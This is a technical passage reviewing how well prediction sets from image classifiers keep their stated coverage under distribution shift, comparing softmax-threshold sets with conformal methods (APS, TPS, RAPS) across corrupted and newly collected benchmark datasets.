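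One can achieve a weaker goal by calibrating a separate cutoff for each of a few groups, such as daytime and night-time photographs. This preserves coverage when the proportions of the groups change, provided the data within each group stay the same.

### Calibrated probabilities and calibrated cutoffs

"Calibration" refers to two operations here. Temperature scaling adjusts the softmax probabilities but does not guarantee the coverage of any set. Conformal calibration guarantees coverage but does not change the probabilities, so a label with a softmax probability of 80% may still be correct only 60% of the time. Many researchers scale the probabilities first and then find the conformal cutoff. They have often assumed that better probabilities would also make the conformal sets smaller.

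Xi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Does confidence calibration improve conformal prediction?*, found the opposite for APS and RAPS. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling reduced the calibration error of a 50-layer network from 8.8 to 3.6 points but enlarged the average APS set from 4.9 to 6.7 labels, with 90% coverage both times. Five other calibration methods also enlarged the sets. Dabah and Tirer (2024), in *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*, report the same pattern for other networks at the 90% level. The table gives average set sizes before and after temperature scaling.

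| Data and network | Fitted T | TPS | APS | RAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet152 | 1.23 | 1.95 → 1.92 | 6.34 → 11.1 | 2.71 → 4.30 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet121 | 1.02 | 2.73 → 2.76 | 9.6 → 11.3 | 4.70 → 4.88 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet50 | 1.52 | 1.62 → 1.57 | 5.31 → 9.14 | 2.88 → 4.96 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 1.76 | 0.91 → 0.91 | 1.04 → 1.13 | 0.98 → 1.05 |

An average below one label means that some sets were empty. For the CIFAR-100 network, about a third of the APS sets grew, half stayed the same size and a small minority shrank, so the growth was not caused by a few extreme inputs.

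Xi and colleagues offer a partial explanation. They prove that lowering the temperature raises the accumulated-probability score of every label, and they derive an upper limit on average set size that falls with the temperature. A falling upper limit doesn't prove that the sets shrink. Dabah and Tirer observed that the sets grew as the temperature rose, even though the cutoff fell. This is probably because a higher temperature moves probability into the noisy tail of unlikely labels, and APS adds up those probabilities. TPS doesn't add probabilities, and its sets hardly changed.

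Larger sets made coverage somewhat more even across classes. Dabah and Tirer also measured how far coverage strayed from 90% in the 5% of classes where it strayed most. For APS on the CIFAR-100 network, temperature scaling reduced this gap from 12.6 to 9.0 points. Someone who wants similar coverage for every class may therefore prefer a higher temperature, even though a lower one gives smaller sets. Very low temperatures do not work for APS, because the computer rounds the smallest probabilities to zero. In tests by Xi and colleagues, sets became large again and over-covered at temperatures below about 0.2.

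### One formula for both methods

All these guarantees assume that the new example is exchangeable with the held-out ones. Under distribution shift it isn't, so its score is no longer equally likely to take each rank. If the new data are harder for the network to classify, high ranks become more likely and coverage falls.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, show this with records of electricity transfers between two Australian states. They used conformal prediction to make 90% intervals for the amount transferred, which are the numerical counterpart of prediction sets. Coverage was 85.2% when they processed the records in time order and 89.9% after they shuffled them at random. Shuffling makes the records exchangeable without altering any of them, so the loss came from changes over time. In another test, they used US counties in the Eastern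 time zone to predict the change in Democratic votes elsewhere in the country, and coverage was only 74.3%.

The uncorrected softmax-threshold rule stops once the running total reaches 1−α, so its list contains exactly the labels whose score is below 1−α. Conformal prediction uses the same score but compares it with the calibrated cutoff τ̂.

Let G(τ) be the share of cases in a dataset whose true label has a score below τ. If both methods use the random tie rule, scores practically never equal the cutoff, so G(τ) is the coverage at cutoff τ.

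| | Coverage on source data | Coverage on shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax-threshold sets | G_source(1−α) | G_shifted(1−α) |
| Conformal sets | G_source(τ̂) ≈ 1−α | G_shifted(τ̂) |

The shift replaces G_source with G_shifted, but both cutoffs stay the same. The calibrated cutoff keeps only the correction from 1−α to τ̂ made on the source data. By the coverage identity, this correction offsets the network's in-set overconfidence on source data but not any overconfidence that the shift adds.

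How much the correction helps depends on how wrong the network was before it. Suppose 90% softmax-threshold sets cover only 80% of the source data, and calibration raises the cutoff to 0.97. On any other data, the conformal sets will also cover at least as much as the softmax-threshold sets. Under shift, their coverage is higher by the share of cases with scores between 0.90 and 0.97, which could be large or close to zero. Coverage on the shifted data may still be far below 90%.

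Temperature scaling may leave little to correct, as in the ImageNet tests by Angelopoulos and colleagues, where softmax-threshold sets for a 152-layer network averaged 9.8 labels and APS sets averaged 10.4. The two methods then return nearly the same sets, so most shifts should reduce their coverage by nearly the same amount. The reductions would differ substantially only if many shifted cases had scores in the narrow gap between the cutoffs.

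### When calibration lowers coverage

When softmax-threshold sets over-cover on source data, calibration lowers the cutoff. Each conformal set then stops at the same label as the softmax-threshold set or earlier, so it can't contain a true label that the softmax-threshold set misses. The conformal sets therefore contain the true label no more often than the softmax-threshold sets on any dataset, whatever the shift. This follows from the formula, although a calibrated method is commonly expected to be safer.

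In the two-feature model from the previous section, for example, the classifier is right on 97.5% of the source data, so more than 90% of the source scores are 0. With enough held-out examples and no random tie rule, the calibrated cutoff is 0 and every list contains only the top label, so coverage equals accuracy.

| | Source data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax-threshold sets, cutoff 0.90 | 98.4% | 84.2% |
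| Conformal sets, cutoff 0 | 97.5% | 75.0% |

Coverage falls below 90% for both methods after the shift, but it falls 9 points further for the calibrated one. The softmax-threshold sets had an unplanned safety margin on the source data, and calibration made the sets smaller by removing part of that margin.

The deduction requires both methods to use the same probabilities, ranking and tie rule. It doesn't apply if only one method uses temperature scaling, or to TPS or RAPS, which use different scores. It also doesn't apply when comparing plain softmax-threshold sets with randomized APS sets, because their tie rules differ.

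### A limit on the change in coverage

For a fixed cutoff, a shift can change coverage by at most the total variation distance between the source and shifted data. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

TV(P, Q) = maximum over all events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

The proof takes one step. "The true label's score is below τ" is itself an event, and its probabilities under the two distributions are G_source(τ) and G_shifted(τ). They can't differ by more than the maximum over all events, so

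|G_source(τ) − G_shifted(τ)| ≤ TV(source, shifted)

The limit applies to both softmax-threshold sets and conformal sets. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) gives the conformal version, which also averages over the held-out examples. Barber and colleagues prove a more general result in which each held-out example may come from a different distribution. For independent examples, their bound contains a factor of two that is unnecessary when all the held-out examples come from one distribution and the test examples come from another.

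Suppose 5% of a garden camera's pictures show thick fog, which never appeared in the source data, and the other 95% come from the source distribution. The distance is 0.05, so sets with 90% coverage on the source data will still have at least 85%. In the worst case, the sets miss every foggy picture and cover 90% of the rest, so coverage is 0.95 × 90% = 85.5%, slightly above that bound.

The same 5-point allowance is much more serious at a high stated coverage level. At 99%, the miss rate can rise from 1% to 6%, six times the rate the user accepted.

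For larger shifts the bound is often too loose to help. In the two-feature model, the share of cases where the misleading feature contradicts the label rises from 5% to 50%, so the distance is 0.45. Coverage of the conformal sets falls by 22.5 points, half of what the bound allows. If the new camera leaves a faint mark on every picture and the old one never did, the two collections have no pictures in common and the distance is 1. The bound then allows any coverage from 0 to 100%, even if the mark has no effect on the classifier.

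Barber and colleagues show that the distance between the distributions of the scores can replace the distance between the distributions of the full data. The score distance is never larger and is often much smaller, because each score is a single number and changes that do not affect the predictions, such as a faint mark the classifier ignores, do not increase it. But computing the true labels' scores on the shifted data requires knowing those labels, and anyone who has them can count how often the sets contain them.

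The distance is hard to obtain without labels. Correia and Louizos call estimating it impractical unless one knows the probability densities of both distributions, and they use other bounds to build a method that resets the cutoff using unlabelled data. Barber and colleagues describe their own bound as meaningless when the distance is very large. They recommend their method, which gives more weight to the most relevant held-out examples, when one has some prior idea of how the data will change.

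The bound also doesn't show whether coverage will be too low or too high, which nobody can predict without further assumptions. Barber and colleagues note that conformal intervals will tend to under-cover if outcomes become noisier over time and over-cover if they become less noisy.

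## Controlled experiments: images altered by known amounts

Softmax-threshold sets keep their stated coverage under a distribution shift only if the network's confidence falls about as fast as its accuracy. Researchers can test this by altering labelled images by a known amount and counting how often the sets still contain the true label. Every altered image keeps its label, so the mix of labels stays the same and any loss of coverage comes from the alteration.

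Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2020) ran the most direct test of this kind in *Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures*. They built 95% softmax-threshold sets from image-classifier predictions already published in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019).

### The networks and the alterations

Ovadia and colleagues tested whether a network that is well calibrated on familiar data stays calibrated when the data change. They used three image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories) and ImageNet. They rotated the digits, or rolled them sideways so that columns pushed off one edge reappeared at the other. They altered the photographs with 16 corruptions, such as noise, blur and reduced contrast, each at five strengths, which gave 80 altered versions of each photographic test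 set. Researchers call the corrupted collections CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C.

The comparison covered seven methods. One was a plain network and another was the same network with temperature scaling, fitted on unaltered images. The other five average several lists of probabilities for each image:

- An ensemble trains ten networks from different random starting points and averages their probabilities.
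- Dropout switches off randomly chosen units in the network, makes a prediction, and repeats this many times.
- Stochastic variational inference (SVI) learns a range of plausible values for each parameter and averages over random draws from those ranges.
- Last-layer dropout and last-layer SVI do the same thing in the final layer only.

Calibration got worse with every method as the corruptions got stronger. For the plain CIFAR-10 network, the median gap between confidence and accuracy over the 80 corrupted versions was 12.7 percentage points, and a quarter of the versions had gaps of at least 28.8. Temperature scaling lowered the median to 4.9 points, but a quarter of the versions still had gaps of at least 18.0. Ensembles lowered these figures to 3.7 and 11.0, and five networks were enough for most of the benefit. By contrast, doubling the number of filters in a single network improved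 neither accuracy nor calibration at medium and high corruption strengths.

These gaps concern only the top label. Kompa and colleagues applied the softmax-threshold rule to the full list of probabilities, which shows how the miscalibration affects prediction sets.

### Coverage before and after

The table gives coverage in percent for four of the methods, with the average number of labels per set in brackets. The figures for altered images are averages over all angles, all distances, or all corruptions and strengths.

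| Images | Plain network | Temperature scaling | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, unaltered | 99.7 (1.03) | 99.9 (1.06) | 99.9 (1.06) | 99.8 (1.04) |
| MNIST, rotated | 47.2 (1.75) | 52.4 (2.27) | 55.2 (2.33) | 51.6 (2.09) |
| MNIST, translated | 48.0 (1.80) | 53.8 (2.35) | 53.3 (2.35) | 54.2 (2.33) |
| CIFAR-10, unaltered | 96.4 (1.26) | 98.5 (1.60) | 98.7 (1.58) | 99.2 (1.49) |
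| CIFAR-10, translated | 93.0 (1.51) | 97.1 (2.13) | 97.0 (2.07) | 98.1 (1.92) |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 82.3 (1.79) | 89.9 (2.64) | 88.6 (2.31) | 91.1 (2.43) |
| ImageNet, unaltered | 95.3 (11) | 96.1 (15) | 96.1 (13) | 97.0 (13) |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 85.3 (81) | 88.3 (105) | 85.8 (88) | 92.3 (105) |

All four methods reach the stated 95% on unaltered images, but none does on corrupted photographs, though the ensemble comes within three points on ImageNet. The margins above 95% on unaltered images are small and not quite exact, since Kompa and colleagues list the plain CIFAR-10 network at 96.4% next to the corruption results and at 96.9% next to the translation results.

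### Over-coverage on familiar images

The digits are the simplest example of why the sets over-cover on familiar data. Nearly every set from the plain network contains a single label, and that label is nearly always right. The sets average 1.03 labels, so at most about 3% of them contain a second label, and coverage can't exceed accuracy by more than about 3 points.

A network can be overconfident and still cover the true label more than 95% of the time, because overshoot can offset up to 5 points of overconfidence at the 95% level. For example, temperature scaling made the plain CIFAR-10 network's sets larger, so the fitted temperature was above 1. The network was therefore overconfident even on unaltered images, yet its sets covered 96.4%.

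Testing this network on familiar images would have revealed no problem at the 95% level. A cutoff calibrated on those images would have been lower than 95%, so coverage would have had less room to fall under the shift before missing the target.

### Sets that grow, but not enough

Corrupting the images increased the size of the plain network's sets from 1.26 to 1.79 labels on CIFAR-10, and from 11 to 81 on ImageNet. This agrees with the finding by Kang and colleagues that predictions become less confident as inputs become less familiar. But accuracy fell faster than confidence, and the sets missed the true label for 17.7% of corrupted CIFAR-10 images, about three and a half times the 5% the user had accepted. The miss rate on corrupted ImageNet images was 14.7%.

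The coverage identity gives a lower limit on the overconfidence behind these misses. The softmax probabilities in every set add up to at least 95%, so in-set overconfidence must have averaged at least 12.7 percentage points on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, 9.7 on corrupted ImageNet images and 47 on rotated digits.

The MNIST result is the least relevant to ordinary use, though it looks the most alarming. The rotations run from 15 to 180 degrees in steps of 15, and few people will give a digit classifier upside-down numbers. At 15 degrees, all seven methods still had at least 95% coverage. An upside-down 6 looks like a 9, so no network could be expected to label it correctly from the image alone. A 0 or an 8 looks the same after half a turn, which is probably why coverage rose again beyond about 120 degrees.

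### What averaging several networks adds

Temperature scaling raised the plain network's coverage on all the altered images, by 7.6 points on corrupted CIFAR-10 and 3.0 on corrupted ImageNet. It can do this only by enlarging the sets, because it doesn't change the order of the labels. On corrupted ImageNet, temperature scaling and the ensemble both averaged 105 labels per set, but coverage was 88.3% with temperature scaling and 92.3% with the ensemble. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble had higher coverage with smaller sets.

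Some of this advantage comes from accuracy. Ovadia and colleagues found that ensembles were the most accurate method on altered photographs, and ranking the true label higher brings it into the set sooner. Disagreement between the networks probably accounts for much of the rest. Suppose one network assigns a blurred photograph 97% for dog and 2% for wolf, while another assigns it 2% for dog and 97% for wolf. A 95% set from either network alone would contain one label. Averaging the two gives each label 49.5%, so the ensemble's set contains both.

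An ensemble can give different probabilities to two images that a single network scores identically, which temperature scaling cannot do. But averaging does not correct an error that all the networks share, such as identifying an animal by its usual background.

SVI had the highest coverage on altered digits, at 71% for rotations and 75% for translations. It reached this coverage with sets of about five labels, half of the ten digits. SVI has no ImageNet figure because Ovadia and colleagues found it difficult to get the method to work on such a large dataset.

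The dropout results show why top-label calibration is a poor substitute for measuring coverage. On ImageNet-C, dropout had a lower median calibration error than temperature scaling (4.3 points against 7.2), but its prediction sets also had lower coverage (85.8% against 88.3%). The two measures agreed better on CIFAR-10-C, where Kompa and colleagues found that ranking the methods by coverage gave almost the same order as ranking by calibration error.

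### The kind and strength of the alteration

An average over 80 corrupted versions does not show the large differences between them. Kompa and colleagues give a standard error of 1.27 points for the plain network's average coverage on ImageNet-C. If they computed standard errors over the 80 versions in the usual way, the standard deviation of coverage across versions was about 11 points for the plain network and about 6 for the ensemble.

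As expected, coverage fell as the corruptions got stronger. At the lowest strength on CIFAR-10-C, ensembles, dropout, temperature scaling and SVI had high coverage for most corruptions. Up to the third strength, ensembles and dropout reached 95% coverage in at least half of their tests, and coverage fell further at higher strengths.

The effect of an alteration also depends on what the network has already learned to tolerate. Rolling images sideways lowered the plain network's coverage by about 4 points on CIFAR-10 and by more than 50 on MNIST. This is probably partly because the CIFAR-10 network was trained on randomly cropped images, which included small displacements, though the two networks also have different designs. With temperature scaling, the sets for rolled CIFAR-10 images contained the true label 97.1% of the time, which is above the stated level, so a visible change in the data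 does not always cause under-coverage.

Kasa, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Conformal Prediction to Distribution Shifts Without Labels*, reported the coverage of softmax-threshold sets at the 90% level for individual corruptions of ImageNet. They also ran split conformal prediction on the same images, with a cutoff calibrated on 25,000 unaltered images. Each cell in the table below gives two coverage percentages, first for the softmax-threshold sets and then for the conformal sets.

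| Corruption | Strength 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 92 / 88 | 92 / 87 | 91 / 86 | 91 / 83 | 90 / 78 |
| Contrast | 91 / 83 | 89 / 78 | 87 / 66 | 83 / 36 | 76 / 9 |
| Motion blur | 91 / 83 | 90 / 74 | 85 / 57 | 77 / 37 | 71 / 27 |
| Gaussian noise | 88 / 79 | 85 / 69 | 79 / 50 | 69 / 26 | 79 / 7 |

The softmax-threshold sets kept their stated coverage at every strength of brightness change but lost 20 points under motion blur. So "strength 5", the highest setting for each corruption, does different amounts of damage depending on the corruption. The 79% coverage reported for the strongest Gaussian noise is probably a misprint, because it is ten points higher than at the next strength down, while conformal coverage keeps falling.

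Kompa and colleagues had not made this comparison. In the 2021 journal version of their study, they explain that conformal methods were outside the group they set out to analyse, and suggest combining the two approaches in future work.

The conformal sets did far worse, only partly because of their calibrated cutoff. Kasa and colleagues used TPS, which lists each label whose probability passes a cutoff. When a classifier loses confidence, softmax-threshold sets grow, but TPS sets can shrink. Suppose a corruption spreads the probability evenly over 50 labels, so that each gets 2%. A 90% softmax-threshold set would then list 45 labels, while TPS with a 10% cutoff would list none. APS adds up probabilities as the softmax-threshold rule does, so its coverage would probably have fallen less steeply, provided its cutoff was near 90%.

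These experiments isolate the effect of one alteration and show how coverage changes as the alteration gets stronger. They can't predict coverage in a new setting, because nobody knows which corruption and strength would match a particular hospital scanner or winter garden. The average of 82.3% over 80 corruptions depends on which corruptions the benchmark's designers chose. New photographs also differ from old ones in ways that filters don't reproduce, such as unfamiliar objects and viewpoints. Testing the effect of those differences requires newly collected images, such as those in CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2.

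### Could set size serve as a warning?

Users can count the labels in a prediction set without knowing the true label. Since shifts tend to enlarge the sets, Kompa and colleagues propose set size as a "soft proxy" for shift. Their main evidence is a correlation of 0.9 between SVI's average set size on MNIST and how far the images were translated, up to 14 pixels, or half the image's width.

That correlation is for one method on one simple dataset under one kind of alteration. Kompa and colleagues describe SVI as the only method whose set size corresponded to the amount of shift on MNIST. The ImageNet result is more encouraging because a rise from 11 labels to 81 would be easy to notice.

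Even if set size rose reliably, the user couldn't tell from it how much coverage had been lost. The plain network's sets averaged 1.75 labels with 47% coverage on rotated digits, and 1.79 labels with 82% coverage on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. After temperature scaling, the sets averaged 2.27 labels with 52% coverage on rotated digits, and 2.13 labels with 97% coverage on translated photographs.

All these sizes are averages over thousands of images. In *Beyond Prediction-Set Size*, Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026) tested whether the size of one image's conformal set can show that the image is corrupted. They mixed clean CIFAR-10 images with corrupted ones and measured how often a corrupted image had a larger set than a clean one, counting ties as half. Random guessing would score 50%. Averaged over 75 combinations of corruption and strength, set size scored 65% at the 99% level, 52%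 at the 95% level and exactly 50% at the 90% level.

The score of exactly 50% means set size carried no information, as happens when every set has one label. Chau and colleagues had replaced empty sets with the top label, which removed one possible warning sign. The entropy of the softmax probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread, scored 69%. The probabilities therefore contained some information about the corruption, but most of it was lost when the method reduced them to a count of labels. Softmax-threshold sets have a similar weakness on easy data, where most of them contain one label.

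With some conformal methods, prediction sets can shrink as corruption gets more severe. In *Predicted Class Correction* (2026), cutoffs calibrated on clean ImageNet images gave sets averaging 1.30 labels at the third strength of contrast corruption but only 0.32 at the fifth, where coverage was 5%. A monitor that looked only for growing sets would have missed this failure, although counting empty sets would have revealed it, since 76% were empty. The softmax-threshold rule always lists at least one label, so it can't produce this warning sign.

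### Do newer networks behave differently?

The coverage figures from Kompa and colleagues are now mainly of historical interest because LeNet, the MNIST network, dates from 1998 and the networks for photographs use a design from 2016. Later studies that repeated the calibration half of the experiment on newer designs found partly different results.

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three older designs (ResNet, ViT and Swin) with three newer ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) on ImageNet-C. As in the 2019 results, the older networks' calibration error rose with every increase in corruption strength. The newer networks were underconfident on clean images, and as the corruptions grew stronger, both their accuracy and their calibration error fell.

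The shift raised confidence relative to accuracy in both groups. The rise was smaller for the newer networks, and it brought them closer to calibration because they had started out underconfident. ConvNeXt remained underconfident even under severe corruption.

Temperature scaling can then increase calibration error on altered images. On clean images it cut ConvNeXt's calibration error from 9.4 points to 1.6. For EVA, however, it raised the error by 1.8 points at strength 4 and by 3.4 points at strength 5. Ovadia and colleagues had already found a similar effect in predictions of ad clicks, where temperature scaling raised the median calibration error under shift from 9.7 to 11.3 points.

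Hekler and colleagues did not build prediction sets, but some effects on such sets follow from the softmax-threshold rule. Correcting an underconfident network normally requires a temperature below 1, which moves probability towards the top-ranked labels. Every softmax-threshold set then stays the same or loses labels, so coverage can't rise on any data, shifted or not. Without the correction, the network's sets probably over-cover on clean images, though this also depends on the probabilities of the lower-ranked labels. If they do over-cover, they can lose more coverage before falling below their stated level.

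Recent training methods don't make every network underconfident. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tests foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks, on satellite images with increasing amounts of cloud. At the third level of cloud, models trained on satellite images had a calibration error of 40.0 points, and 40.3 after temperature scaling fitted on clear images. Ensembles helped some models at moderate levels, but not reliably. For Prithvi-v2-300, an ensemble reduced the error by 2.6 points at the third level but increased it by 2.7 at the fifth.

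## Benchmark comparisons: newly collected photographs, sketches and unfamiliar subtypes

Blurring or darkening a photograph doesn't change its subject, pose or background. To test broader changes, researchers collect new images and label them with the existing categories. Five such collections recur in the experiments, all based on ImageNet's categories.

- ImageNet-V2 contains 10,000 new photographs, which its makers gathered by the same procedure as the original test images.
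- ImageNet-Sketch contains about 50,000 sketches of objects in the same 1,000 categories.
- ImageNet-R contains 30,000 drawings, cartoons and other renditions of objects in 200 of the categories.
- ImageNet-A contains 7,500 photographs that people can label correctly but that a 50-layer network, ResNet-50, got wrong.
- Living-17 groups animal breeds under 17 broader labels. Its "domestic cat" is a tiger cat or an Egyptian cat in the source data, and a Persian or a Siamese cat in the shifted data.

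These images differ from the source photographs in many ways at once, so tests on them can measure how much coverage drops but can't attribute the drop to a particular change. Such a test shows whether a temperature or cutoff still works after the shift only if the experimenters fitted it on the source photographs. If they fitted it on the new images, the test shows only how well recalibrating with new labels works.

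### The uncorrected rule with fresh calibration

Angelopoulos and colleagues ran their comparison of nine classifiers on ImageNet-V2 as well as ImageNet. On ImageNet, they repeated the test 100 times, each time drawing 20,000 images for calibration and another 20,000 for evaluation. They applied temperature scaling before every method, so the softmax-threshold, APS and RAPS sets started from the same probabilities and differed only in where the list of labels stopped.

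On ImageNet, softmax-threshold sets contained the true label for 88.5% to 89.6% of images at the 90% level and 93.7% to 94.4% at the 95% level. The methods differed much more in set size, as the 90% results for three of the classifiers show.

| Classifier and data | Accuracy | Softmax-threshold coverage | Softmax-threshold set size | APS set size | RAPS set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101, ImageNet | 79.3% | 88.9% | 17.1 | 19.7 | 2.0 |
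| ResNeXt-101, ImageNet-V2 | 67.8% | 88.8% | 43.0 | 50.8 | 6.2 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 78.3% | 89.5% | 9.8 | 10.4 | 2.1 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet-V2 | 67.0% | 89.6% | 25.8 | 27.2 | 5.7 |
| Inception, ImageNet | 69.5% | 88.5% | 75.4 | 89.1 | 5.3 |
| Inception, ImageNet-V2 | 57.3% | 89.3% | 145 | 155 | 20.5 |

For ResNeXt-101 on ImageNet, softmax-threshold sets were more than eight times as large as RAPS sets, because their last few percent of probability comes from many labels with tiny, noisy probabilities. Suppose a classifier gives its top three labels 88% in total and spreads the other 12% evenly over the remaining 997. Each of those labels then has about 0.012%, so getting from 88% to 90% takes 167 more labels. APS has the same problem, and its sets are slightly larger because its cutoff is above 90%.

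The penalty in RAPS usually stops the list before the tail of unlikely labels. Calibration makes up for the lost coverage by raising the cutoff, which adds labels to the lists for easy images. With a heavy penalty, ResNet-152's coverage rose from 95% to 98% on images where its top label was correct, but fell to zero on images whose true label ranked seventh or lower. This does little harm on ImageNet, where the true label ranks that low for only about 5% of images.

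For their ImageNet-V2 experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues refitted the temperature, along with the APS and RAPS cutoffs, on 5,000 labelled ImageNet-V2 images. They evaluated all the methods on another 5,000 from the same collection, so there was no shift between calibration and test images. The softmax-threshold sets contained the true label for 88.8% to 89.7% of test images, although accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower than on ImageNet. The networks had not trained on ImageNet-V2, but the refitted temperature could correct for their lower accuracy by flattening the probabilities and enlarging the sets. The results therefore don't show that the uncorrected rule withstands distribution shift.

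With only the temperature refitted on 5,000 labelled images, coverage came within 1.2 points of the stated level for all nine classifiers. The experiment doesn't show what coverage would have been with the old temperature.

### Cutoffs left on the original photographs

Yilmaz and Heckel calibrated APS, TPS and RAPS to cover the true label 90% of the time on ImageNet photographs, then applied them to ImageNet-Sketch without changing the cutoffs. Coverage fell to 64% with APS and 38% with TPS and RAPS, so the sets missed the true label in 36% and 62% of cases instead of the intended 10%.

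On Living-17, APS coverage fell from 90% to 68%. This loss is more surprising, because every image is still an ordinary photograph of an animal whose broad label appeared in the training data. The 18-layer network was trained from scratch on the source breeds alone. If the only domestic cats in its training data were tiger cats and Egyptian cats, it may have learned to recognize domestic cats partly by their striped or spotted coats, which a Siamese cat doesn't have. This would be a real example of a feature that stops predicting the label, as in the two-feature model.

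Kasa and Taylor (2023), in *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift*, ran the same kind of test on ResNets, which are convolutional networks, and on two families of vision transformers, ViT and DeiT. ViT was trained first on a larger version of ImageNet, while DeiT was trained only on the ordinary one. Kasa and Taylor set the cutoffs using half of ImageNet's validation images and averaged the results over ten random splits. Each cell below gives coverage in percent for TPS, APS and RAPS, in that order, at the 90% level.

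| Network | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.9 / 86.3 / 76.6 | 50.4 / 71.0 / 48.9 | 2.9 / 20.3 / 2.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5 / 86.1 / 78.2 | 53.4 / 72.3 / 52.8 | 17.6 / 40.2 / 16.5 |
| DeiT-B | 81.3 / 87.7 / 83.8 | 55.4 / 80.9 / 62.6 | 46.9 / 74.5 / 59.1 |
| ViT-B | 80.5 / 87.7 / 84.3 | 58.1 / 83.6 / 67.9 | 48.6 / 80.3 / 63.6 |

ImageNet-V2 is the mildest of these shifts, since its makers tried to reproduce the original collection. Even so, TPS missed the true label about twice as often as it should have. A loss of coverage matters more at high stated levels. In a separate test at the 99% level, ResNet-50's coverage on ImageNet-V2 was 97%, so its miss rate was 3%, three times the stated 1%.

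The ResNet-50 results on ImageNet-A are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the collection includes only photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. The network's accuracy there was 0.03%. The photographs were not selected using the errors of the two transformers in the table, yet these models still lost between 10 and 43 points.

A more accurate network did not always retain more coverage. ViT-B was 11 points more accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet-V2, but with TPS both covered about 81%. ViT-B's higher accuracy had allowed a stricter cutoff on the source photographs, so its TPS sets on ImageNet-V2 were smaller, averaging 1.2 labels compared with 2.5 for ResNet-50.

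### Why methods with smaller sets lose more

Yilmaz and Heckel observe that conformal methods with smaller sets tend to lose more coverage under the same shift. Much of the reason is visible in results on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The table gives ResNet-152's coverage by the rank of the true label, as measured by Angelopoulos and colleagues. The RAPS column uses the heavy penalty described above. The last column is a hypothetical mix of ranks for a shift that makes the images harder to classify.

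| Rank of true label | APS coverage | RAPS coverage | TPS coverage | Share of ImageNet images | Share after invented shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 98% | 100% | 78.3% | 40% |
| 2–3 | 78% | 86% | 81% | 12.9% | 18% |
| 4–6 | 68% | 64% | 23% | 3.6% | 10% |
| 7–10 | 63% | 0% | 0% | 1.7% | 7% |
| 11–100 | 55% | 0% | 0% | 3.1% | 20% |
| 101–1,000 | 23% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 5% |

All three methods average about 90% coverage on ImageNet. TPS covers nearly every easy image and almost no difficult ones, while APS misses some easy images and covers many difficult ones. If coverage at each rank stayed the same after the invented shift, APS would cover 75% of images, RAPS 61% and TPS 57%. The methods with smaller sets lose more coverage because the shift moves images into ranks they never covered.

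In practice, coverage at each rank changes because networks usually become less confident on unfamiliar images. APS sets then grow, since APS adds labels until their total probability reaches the cutoff. TPS sets may not grow at all, because each label has to pass the cutoff on its own. In Kasa and Taylor's tests, ViT-B's APS sets grew from 4.6 labels on ImageNet to 9.1 on ImageNet-V2, while its TPS sets grew only from 1.19 to 1.22.

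RAPS adds up probabilities, but its penalty depends on a label's rank and not on how uncertain the network is. For the transformers, Kasa and Taylor set the penalty at 0.1 for each label after the second. The twelfth label then has a total penalty of 1.0, equal to the sum of all the softmax probabilities, so it will almost never enter the set.

The pattern isn't guaranteed to hold, and the ResNet figures for RAPS don't fit it well. On ImageNet, ResNet-50's RAPS sets averaged 3.8 labels and its TPS sets 2.1, yet RAPS lost more coverage on ImageNet-V2. The RAPS sets also shrank to an average of 2.3 labels on ImageNet-V2, although the same network's TPS and APS sets grew. RAPS may have been run with a stronger penalty on ImageNet-V2 than on the original photographs.

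APS achieves its higher coverage by producing long lists of labels. The highest coverage on ImageNet-V2 was 90.1%, from a small DeiT network with APS, but the sets averaged 133 labels, too many for most people to use to identify an object.

### What the uncorrected rule would have covered

A limited search found no study that compared the uncorrected rule with source-calibrated conformal sets on the same natural shift. They can still be partly compared in theory, because softmax-threshold and APS sets add up the same probabilities. If both use the same tie rule, the one with the higher cutoff contains the true label at least as often on any data.

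For the nine classifiers of Angelopoulos and colleagues, the uncorrected rule covered slightly less than 90% on ImageNet, so calibration set the APS cutoff above 90%. If they had kept the ImageNet temperature and cutoffs for the shifted images, APS would have covered at least as much as the uncorrected rule. The difference would probably have been small for most of them, because the two kinds of set were almost the same size. The uncorrected rule would fall further behind APS on an overconfident network without temperature scaling, since calibration would have to raise the cutoff more. It would instead cover at least as much as APS on networks whose softmax-threshold sets over-cover on the source data, which is likely for underconfident designs such as ConvNeXt.

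TPS and RAPS use different scores, so we can't use this argument to rank them against the uncorrected rule. But softmax-threshold sets, like APS sets, get longer as confidence falls, so they should usually cover the true label more often than TPS or heavily penalized RAPS sets. Kasa and colleagues (2024) found this for TPS on corrupted photographs.

Their results can also be compared indirectly with those for APS, which Kasa and Taylor tested on the same corruptions in 2023. The table gives coverage in percent, averaged over five strengths. The 2023 study used ResNet-50.

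| Corruption | TPS, 2023 | TPS, 2024 | APS, 2023 | Softmax-threshold sets, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 83 | 84 | 90 | 91 |
| Contrast | 51 | 54 | 88 | 85 |
| Motion blur | 53 | 56 | 86 | 83 |

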